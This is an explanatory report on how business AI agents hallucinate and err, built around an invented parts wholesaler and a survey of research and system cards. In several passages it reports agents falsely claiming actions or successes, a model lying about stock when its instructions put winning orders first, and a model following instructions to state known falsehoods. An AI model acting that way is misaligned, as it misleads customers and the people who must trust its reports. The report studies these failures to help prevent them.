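# Hallucinations and Errors in Business AI Agents That Act on Incomplete Information

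## What counts as a hallucination, an error and a commitment

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or placing orders, over a series of steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, quote prices, reorder stock and report on finished work. Like chatbots, agents sometimes state things that are false or that their sources don't support, which researchers call hallucination. A chatbot's false statement does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent can send a false statement to a customer, or place an order based on it, before anyone in the company has read it.

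Agents also go wrong without inventing anything, though many writers call all of these faults hallucinations. A company that wants to prevent them has to tell them apart, because they need different fixes.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It cannot open a stock record or send an email on its own. A second piece of software, the harness, does these things. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that mediates between what the model writes and what happens outside the model.

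Suppose a customer emails a wholesaler of machine parts on Tuesday to ask for 400 bearings by Friday, and the wholesaler's agent handles the message. The harness first assembles the context, which is the text the model will work from. The context starts with the company's standing instructions to quote from the current price list and promise only goods that the company can ship. The customer's email follows. The harness may also search the company's files and add passages that look relevant, in this case a page on delivery times.

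The model then writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, to look up the bearings in the stock record. As the software developer Simon Willison explains, the model only writes the request. The harness carries it out and returns the result as more text, here a line with the figure 520. The model continues from there, and its next tool call might send the reply. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, summarizes this arrangement as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

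The last component is memory. A context has a limited size, so on a long job the harness replaces older material with a summary, or the agent writes notes to a file and reads them back later. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail that turns out to matter.

The documents, records, instructions and tool results make up the agent's reference information. They reach the model as text, mixed with text that the model wrote itself. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common agent frameworks erase the boundary between the two. A part number that the model made up in an earlier step can look just like one that came from a database.

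The wholesaler's stock record counts the units on the shelf but omits reservations, which the sales staff keep in a separate order book. Of the 520 bearings, 200 are reserved for another customer, so only 320 are free. The agent compares 520 with 400 and replies, "Yes, we can deliver 400 units by Friday."

### Errors, gaps and commitments

An error is any output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task, whatever the cause. Here the standard is the instruction to promise only what the company can ship. The reply is an error by that standard, even though the agent copied every figure correctly.

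A gap is something the task depends on that is missing from the reference information, out of date, contradictory or not retrieved. Examples are the absent reservations, last year's price list, two delivery pages with different cut-off times, and a note in the files that the search didn't return. A gap doesn't always lead to an error. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files travel receipts and has a hotel charge flagged for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the figure for the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or act, for instance by handing the question to a person.

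A commitment is a statement or action by an agent that others may rely on and that takes the business money or effort to keep or undo. The reply about Friday is a commitment, and so is a purchase order to a supplier, even if the agent tells no customer about it. Checking the stock record is not a commitment, and neither is writing a draft that a salesperson reads before it goes out. Commitments are not faults in themselves, since the wholesaler installed the agent partly to make them.

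What an agent says it did can differ from what it actually did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an agent's closing message, such as "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. A mistake in either can harm a business, because the traveller will plan around the message even if the database has no reservation.

### Hallucination

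"Hallucination" is harder to define. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization applied it to anything the source document does not support, true or not, and later writers applied it to fluent falsehoods in general. These meanings can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct.

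Liu, Gangal and colleagues treat such disputes as disagreements about three settings: a reference world *W* that fixes what is true, a view *V* of that world available to the model, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Given an input *x*, a truth function *T* labels each claim *c* in the answer true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes "there are enough unreserved bearings for your order". The claim is false if *W* is the real warehouse, but unknown if *W* is the stock record alone, because the record has no column for reservations.

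For a business, it is more useful to judge an agent's statements against the information it had than against the real warehouse. Otherwise, an agent that faithfully copied a bad record would be hallucinating, and the word would no longer separate a fault in the model from a fault in the records. By this standard, a hallucination is a specific statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported, judged by the material the model had or by what it could know. What it could know includes what it learned in training, so an agent needs no document to state that an M8 bolt is nominally eight millimetres across.

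Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for much the same standard in *HalluLens*. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They count this answer as a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

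The phrase "presents as fact" also matters. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a hallucination is a confident wrong answer, and that answers such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe" should be classified separately. In their audit of 91 research papers, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. By this test, an agent that writes "the record shows 520, but I can't see reservations" has not hallucinated.

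Research on agents often uses "hallucination" more broadly. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) applies it to "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes missed tool calls and arithmetic errors, and labels a run (one attempt by an agent at one task) as hallucinated whenever its final answer is wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) is somewhat narrower and looks for actions unfaithful to the instructions, the history of the run or what the agent observed. A broad definition suits a researcher who wants to find the step where a run went wrong. It would help the wholesaler less, because the wholesaler would learn that the agent "hallucinates" but not whether to change the model or the stock record.

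### Inventing, guessing and other ways to be wrong

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) classify errors more finely than most researchers do. For *Agent-Diff*, they gave agents office tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, then had another language model check 4,032 runs for 31 types of error. They count an error as a hallucination when the agent makes up information or states made-up information as true. Besides a catch-all, they list six types of hallucination, shown here with examples from the invented wholesaler.

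| Type in Agent-Diff | What the agent does | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Asserts an invented ID, name, time or address | Queries the stock record with a made-up part number |
| State | Makes up a state of affairs in the system | Tells the customer that a reservation exists when none does |
| Action | Claims a step that appears nowhere in the run | Writes that it has emailed the warehouse |
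| Outcome | Claims success against the evidence | Reports an order as placed after the system rejected it |
| Capability | Credits a tool with a power it lacks | Offers to reroute a van with a tool that only reads timetables |
| Context | Refers to information found nowhere in the run | Cites a discount "agreed last month" |

A hallucination can be as small as one made-up ID in a tool call. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, opened a direct message in Slack and received the channel ID DUPUX56JRI2. Two steps later it used a made-up ID, D01L06A7W3N, and the system could not find the channel. No customer read anything false, but the tool call falsely implied that the channel existed.

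Guessing without checking is a different type in this scheme, an assumption error, which is grouped with the reasoning errors. A run by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comes close to it. The agent had to give a Linear task high priority, which required a numeric code. It tried to look up the codes, got nothing back and entered 3, when the right code was 2. Pysklo and colleagues classify this run as a parameter error, although the agent guessed the code.

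The wholesaler's agent also guesses, treating units on the shelf as units for sale. If it writes only "Yes, we can deliver 400 units by Friday", it has acted on an unchecked assumption. If it adds "none of these units is reserved", it has hallucinated, because it has stated a specific fact without evidence. "We have 400 available" falls in between, and two careful annotators might disagree about it. If "available" means free to sell, as a buyer will probably take it, the record does not support the statement. Requiring the agent to check the order book before any promise would fix the unchecked assumption. A filter that compares the agent's figures with its sources would catch the made-up sentence about reservations but miss the promise.

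The distinction becomes unclear again when Pysklo and colleagues merge their 31 types into six categories for reporting. They count both invented and mistyped parameters as "parameter errors", so the merged "hallucination" category excludes made-up IDs. Oddly, their example of that category is the Slack run.

The wording of a false statement does not always show what type of error it is, because a wrong sum and a lie can both give the customer a specific but false detail. If the run shows that the agent had the right figure, or everything it needed to work the figure out, it makes sense to name the error after what the agent did with that information and to keep "hallucination" for content that the model supplied itself.

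In a reasoning slip, the agent has the right information but reasons from it incorrectly. Suppose the agent can read the order book, subtracts 200 from 520, gets 420 instead of 320, and accepts the order. Agent-Diff classifies such quantitative mistakes as one type of error and forgetting something that happened earlier in the run as another. Doing the subtraction in code would prevent this slip, but giving the agent more documents would not.

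*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lying" for cases where a model can give the true answer but has an incentive, explicit or implied, to give a false one. An agent is lying if it has worked out that 320 bearings are available but writes that 400 are, because its instructions put winning the order above everything else. Fixing this requires rewriting the instructions, since better records would not help.

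When an agent accurately repeats an outdated document, its answer is an error but not a hallucination, because the agent has neither invented anything nor reasoned badly. For example, a wholesaler's delivery page might still list a Thursday van to a customer's town even though the wholesaler cancelled that route in June. A more truthful model would repeat the page just as accurately, so somebody has to correct the page.

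### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent quotes $7.40 a bearing without opening the price list, and the list price happens to be $7.40. By the definition above, this is a hallucination, because the figure had no support. Kim and colleagues would not call it one, and neither would Liu, Gangal and colleagues, since both require something false. Philosophers also treat lucky successes as a separate case. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) cites Robert Nozick's point that a lucky guess is not knowledge, because nothing justifies it, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between success through competence and success by luck. The practical reason to count the quote as a hallucination is that an agent that made up this price will make up the next one too.

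The lucky quote is also an error if the task is to quote from the list, as the wholesaler's instructions require, but not if the task is just to give the right price. So a hallucination can still produce a correct result, and a check on results alone will miss it, because only the record of the run shows that the agent never looked at the list.

The remedy here is to make the agent look up the price. Kim and colleagues propose testing a wrong answer by rewording the question several ways, without adding hints, to see whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, the model has the knowledge but applies it unreliably, and simple changes to the prompt may help. If none does, the model probably needs outside information. This is nearly always the case for a wholesaler's current prices, since they change and a model's training data rarely includes them. Teaching the agent to abstain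 would stop it from inventing prices, but the customer would still be waiting for one, because abstaining adds no knowledge, as Bang and colleagues point out.

The promise of 400 bearings by Friday is neither true nor false on Tuesday, because Friday has not happened. Liu, Gangal and colleagues assign the value "unknown" to a claim that nobody can yet evaluate, and they say explicitly that evaluators should not automatically treat such claims as hallucinations. The promise is a commitment, and here a bad one, so it counts as an error but not a hallucination. Any statement of present fact that comes with it, such as "I have set the units aside for you", needs to be judged separately.

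It is fairer and more useful to judge the commitment by what the agent had checked when it made it than by what happens on Friday, because the wholesaler can control what its agent checks but not whether other customers cancel. If the other customer cancelled on Thursday, all 400 bearings could ship on time, but that would be luck, as the $7.40 was. A filter that looks for false statements would not catch the problem on Tuesday, because nothing the agent has said is false at that point. It would help to have a rule about what the agent must confirm before it promises, or a limit on what it may promise without a person's approval.

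Last, a trade customer asks how long it has to return unused parts. The agent's search finds the page for retail customers, which gives 30 days, and the agent answers "30 days". The trade page, which the search missed, also gives 30 days. The answer is correct and comes from a real company document, so the agent invented nothing. But the retail page does not apply to trade customers, so by a standard that requires the right source, this is a retrieval error but not a hallucination. If the agent had written "under our trade policy", it would have attributed the figure to a page it had not retrieved, and that attribution would be a hallucination.

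Human reviewers are likely to miss this mistake. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people rated model answers over three rounds and often confused correctness with groundedness, which is whether an answer rests on its sources. A reviewer at the wholesaler who sees "30 days" and remembers the same figure will probably approve the answer. The mistake stays hidden until the company changes one of the two pages. The company can fix it by labeling the pages by customer type so that the search can distinguish them.

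## Why current models still state what they do not know

If a customer asks the wholesaler's agent for a price that it has not looked up, the agent may write "$7.40" instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace this habit to the way developers train and test language models. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

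In November 2025, three popular chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the initial stage of training, produces a model that makes false statements even if everything it learned from was true. They also argue that later training removes many of these errors, but that most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. They prove the first claim as a theorem about idealized models and support the second with simple arithmetic, a survey of ten tests and an experiment.

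### How true text leads to false statements

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers then refine it in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Models can learn false statements from false training text, so Kalai and colleagues excluded this cause by assuming that all the training text is true. A base model could then avoid errors by reciting passages from its training data or by always writing "I don't know". But as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) noted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the first version of the paper, such a model would not match the distribution of the training text, which is the basic goal of pretraining.

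To show that a good predictor must make errors, they compare writing with the easier job of judging. Imagine a quiz that asks of each text, "Is this valid?" Half the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are a random sample of all plausible false texts. Any base model can take this quiz. It marks a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false texts. If |*V*| is the number of valid texts, then

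error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a false text, and the misclassification rate is the share of the quiz it gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. When both terms are small, a base model's error rate is roughly at least twice its misclassification rate.

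The factor of two comes from the make-up of the quiz. False texts make up half of it and are equally likely, so each has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|). The model marks a false text as valid only if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates the text at least twice as often as the text appears in the quiz. The model can also make the opposite mistake and mark a true text as invalid. If *δ* is small, the model gives the texts it marks as invalid about as much total probability as the training data does. Each true text among them can have only a small part of that probability, so most of it goes to false texts.

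If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, there are 365 possible statements about the date, 1 true and 364 false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it marks them all as invalid. It is wrong only on the true half of the quiz, so its misclassification rate is one half. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

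Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has learned them can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so the bound is low and the model rarely misspells a word.

Models also make errors when the information is available but they represent it badly. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and found the single D. Invented references may have a similar cause, since the titles of real publications usually appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such titles less reliably than a database would. An agent that fills in part numbers from memory could have the same trouble, even if the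 catalogue is widely available online.

### Facts that appear only once

According to Kalai and colleagues, the theorem implies that a base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, should be at least about as high as the singleton rate. The singleton rate is the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

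The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample belong to people who appear only once, about a fifth of any further birthdays will probably belong to people who have not appeared at all. A base model imitates its training text, so it names a date for these unseen people as often as the text would, and almost every date is wrong. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing birthdays as if someone drew them at random after training, so no training method can anticipate them.

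The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many never appear, though the model may still get right the ones that appear once. The supplement constructs a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data and still errs at close to the singleton rate.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate (sr):

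error rate ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, a *δ* of zero and a billion examples, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it is about 8%, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets. For country capitals, which all appear many times, the singleton rate is zero and the bound implies no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

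### What the theorems assume

The result depends on calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match how often things happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. The term *δ* measures a weak form of calibration by comparing the shares of the training text and of the model's own output to which the model assigns probabilities above the quiz's threshold. If these shares differed, multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by some constant would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining should already have made that correction.

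OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, but post-training with reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. The bound does not imply that the post-trained models businesses use must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues agree, and expect a model that has learned not to hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in their sense.

They also assume that every question has one correct answer, written in one way, and that knowing one answer doesn't help with another. A wholesaler's prices don't quite fit the last assumption, because a larger bearing usually costs more. That pattern might help a model guess a price that is nearly right, but the customer would still get the wrong quote.

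The theorems treat all errors as equally bad, so a biography with one false sentence counts the same as one with ten. They also don't account for context that the model never receives. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a user who means landlines asks about phones, and the model answers about cellphones. Many gaps in business records are of this kind, since nothing the model receives shows that the order book exists.

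An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, was further from ordinary ideas of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact there is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it was true. The newer papers instead divide texts into valid ones and errors from the start.

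### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Post-training corrects many of a base model's errors, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues think it leaves others uncorrected because of how developers measure success. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero, even at 1 in 365.

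"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests, including GPQA, which asks graduate-level questions, and SWE-bench, which asks for software repairs. Nine of them give no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

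This kind of scoring can rank the less reliable model first. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

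Kalai and colleagues finally argue that these scores shape the models, because developers choose data, architectures and training methods with the scores in mind. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model under two scoring rules and comparing how often it guessed. Their evidence shows that the tests reward guessing, but they can only infer how much of today's hallucination results from this.

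Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. Search often supplies the answer, but when it fails, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting that the answer is unknown. An agent that searches the company's files and finds nothing has the same incentive.

Some tests do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that covers business, law, health and other fields. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, scores models from −100 to 100. Refusing to answer carries no penalty, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in the first results, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests will change much, because these rarely appear on the main leaderboards.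 They want to change how the established tests are scored instead.

### The correctness threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining only if *p* is above *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold.

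| Penalty for a wrong answer, *L* | Correctness threshold, *t* | Expected score at an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and abstain when it is 9, even though its knowledge is the same in both cases. Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

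The wholesaler could count the points in dollars. If a correct quote from memory earns $10 and a wrong one costs $90, then *L* is 9, and an agent that quotes when it is 80% sure loses an average of $10 per quote. The formula assumes that abstaining costs nothing, which is rarely true in business. If every unanswered customer also costs the wholesaler $10, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. An agent can often do better than quoting from memory or abstaining by looking up the price or asking for the missing information.

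Human exams and machine learning have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the model has to infer how bad an error would be. No single hidden penalty suits both an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, and an invented capacity limit for an elevator, which could do a lot. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A company could put one in its agent's standing instructions, but that would help only if the model can estimate its chance of being right well enough to follow it.

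### An experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on four models from late 2025 or earlier: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico.

They also tried a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it knows, while its made-up answers vary between attempts.

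The table shows each model's results without and with the check. The percentages are shares of all 4,326 questions, from runs where the prompt did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they could be off by a point. The last column gives the average score when the prompt stated the rubric, with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with the rubric stated, *L* = 1 |
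|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rubric was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

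Abstaining would be pointless at a penalty of zero, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains of one or two points at zero come from this different method, which makes the comparison at that penalty less straightforward.

Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rubric. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. So a company cannot rely on its agent to comply when told to answer only if it is 90% sure.

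The rates themselves are weak evidence about business use, because *SimpleQA* uses questions chosen adversarially against GPT-4's answers, which makes them hard by design. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics in the benchmark, and built a cleaner 1,000-question version called SimpleQA Verified. These faults affect the absolute rates more than the comparison of each model with itself.

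### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Many writers believe that no retraining or rescoring will eliminate hallucination. The 2025 version of the paper lists several sources that take this view, including Xu and colleagues (2024) and a *Scientific American* article titled "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating".

There are serious theoretical arguments that some errors are unavoidable. The theorem on pretraining shows that a base model that fits its training text well must make some false statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off for broad classes of languages, in which a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce many valid ones. Some questions are also too hard for any computer, such as what a well-encrypted message says.

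Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It can look up the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, for example, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. It cannot decrypt the message either, but "I don't know" is a valid answer.

The reply refutes the claim that every language system must hallucinate. It is a weaker answer to the trade-off, because the database avoids false statements by answering very few questions. It does not show that a model could answer as wide a range of questions as today's assistants do without ever inventing anything. But a business may not need that range. An agent that only quotes prices from a list does much the same job as the database, and the company can program it to decline everything else.

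### Whether models can tell what they know

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that such signs exist. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, help predict whether its answer is accurate, and so does asking the model whether it is. Researchers have also tried to use these internal signals directly. Inference-Time Intervention shifts some activations toward truthful answers, and DoLa compares the predictions of different layers of the network. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

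GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA support the same conclusion. Given an open rubric with instructions to always make its best guess, the model almost completely stopped abstaining. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of the questions, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

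This supports the view that incentives are part of the problem, since a model can have useful information about its own uncertainty and still guess. But the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that incentives are not the only cause, because the models answered too often even when the prompt stated the penalty. Incentives may still explain this result if years of right-or-wrong scoring trained the models to guess and one sentence in a prompt cannot undo that training. Another explanation is that the models' internal signal of uncertainty is too coarse to distinguish a 70% chance of being right from a 90% chance. Training a model under open rubrics would help settle the question.

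Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In early results on *SimpleQA*, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined far more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did, perhaps because reasoning helped them detect uncertainty. This is surprising because developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers, which might be expected to encourage guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning". Yet OpenAI's reasoning models differ widely from one another, with o4-mini abstaining on only 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 63.2%. Reasoning training alone therefore cannot determine how often a model abstains, and what the developer rewards during that training probably matters more.

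### What has improved in recent models

Developers publish a system card with most major releases, which reports safety tests and often hallucination results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counts how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. The test may make a new model look somewhat better than it is, because the conversations were chosen for older models' errors. OpenAI also warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

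Another test in the card is closer to a business agent's situation. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The test ran without the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products to discourage such omissions.

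Error rates rose and then fell across three recent releases. Aigazine reports figures from an earlier OpenAI card, based on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 1.1% of cases, GPT-5.1 Thinking in 1.5% and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 0.8%. The share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then to 5.8%. These rates are far below GPT-5's 44% on SimpleQA, mainly because everyday questions are much easier.

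Anthropic's results are mixed as well. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested up to then on nearly every honesty measure, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. But Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though it would score higher on a test that counted only right answers.

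Mythos 5.1 is also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. This is lying rather than hallucination, but it matters to businesses because they write such instructions.

Google's gains have come largely from increasing its models' knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On Google DeepMind's own FACTS tests, the error rate fell by 55% for questions answered with a search tool and by 35% for questions answered from memory. The Decoder notes that GPT-5 was sometimes more cautious than its competitors on these tests. These figures predate Gemini 4. Such gains do little to prevent errors about private facts, like a wholesaler's current prices.

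### Comparing drafts in business documents

A company can add a consistency check without retraining a model. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes one, called HUMBR, that Meta uses to turn legal rules into specifications for its engineers. HUMBR compares whole drafts and picks the one that agrees best with the others.

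At Meta, four models each write four drafts of the same passage, at four settings of randomness. HUMBR scores the similarity of every pair of drafts, weighting meaning at 65% and wording at 35%, and selects the draft with the highest average similarity to the rest. If that draft scores below 0.8, the system abstains and flags the passage as ambiguous. Otherwise, a legal expert edits the draft and decides whether to approve it, so the system makes no commitments by itself.

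The method relies on true answers resembling one another more than false ones do. Fang and colleagues calculate how often a wrong answer gets through when this holds only partly. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the system accepts an answer that 70% of the 16 drafts support. If all the drafts err independently, a wrong answer gets through about once in 100 million cases. If drafts by the same model tend to share errors, with a correlation of 0.5, one gets through about once in 10,000. That is why Meta uses several models. Even the second figure holds only if different models err independently.

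In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred HUMBR's draft to one written by a lawyer without AI in 30 of the 37 cases on which both reviewers agreed, which is a small sample. Reviewers found no fault in 44.5% of HUMBR's drafts and 28.0% of the lawyers'. Most of this difference came from missing content, which they found in 28.0% of the lawyers' drafts but only 0.8% of HUMBR's. That gap is partly due to the test format, because reviewers saw isolated passages. Lawyers define a term once for a whole document, so some definitions only seemed to be missing.

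HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source less often than the lawyers' did (2.5% against 4.7%), but more of them contained uncited references (25.2% against 12.4%). Many of these references were numbers that a model had calculated from the text but that the text did not state. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically a form of hallucination, but consider it less serious than leaving something out. It might be more serious for an engineer who has to build to one of those numbers.

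This kind of check could help the wholesaler catch invented prices, because 16 drafts written without the price list would probably contain different prices. It would not have stopped the promise of 400 bearings, because every draft would be based on the same incomplete stock record, and all 16 could contain the same claim that the order can ship by Friday.

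## Incomplete information and the choice to ask, look up or guess

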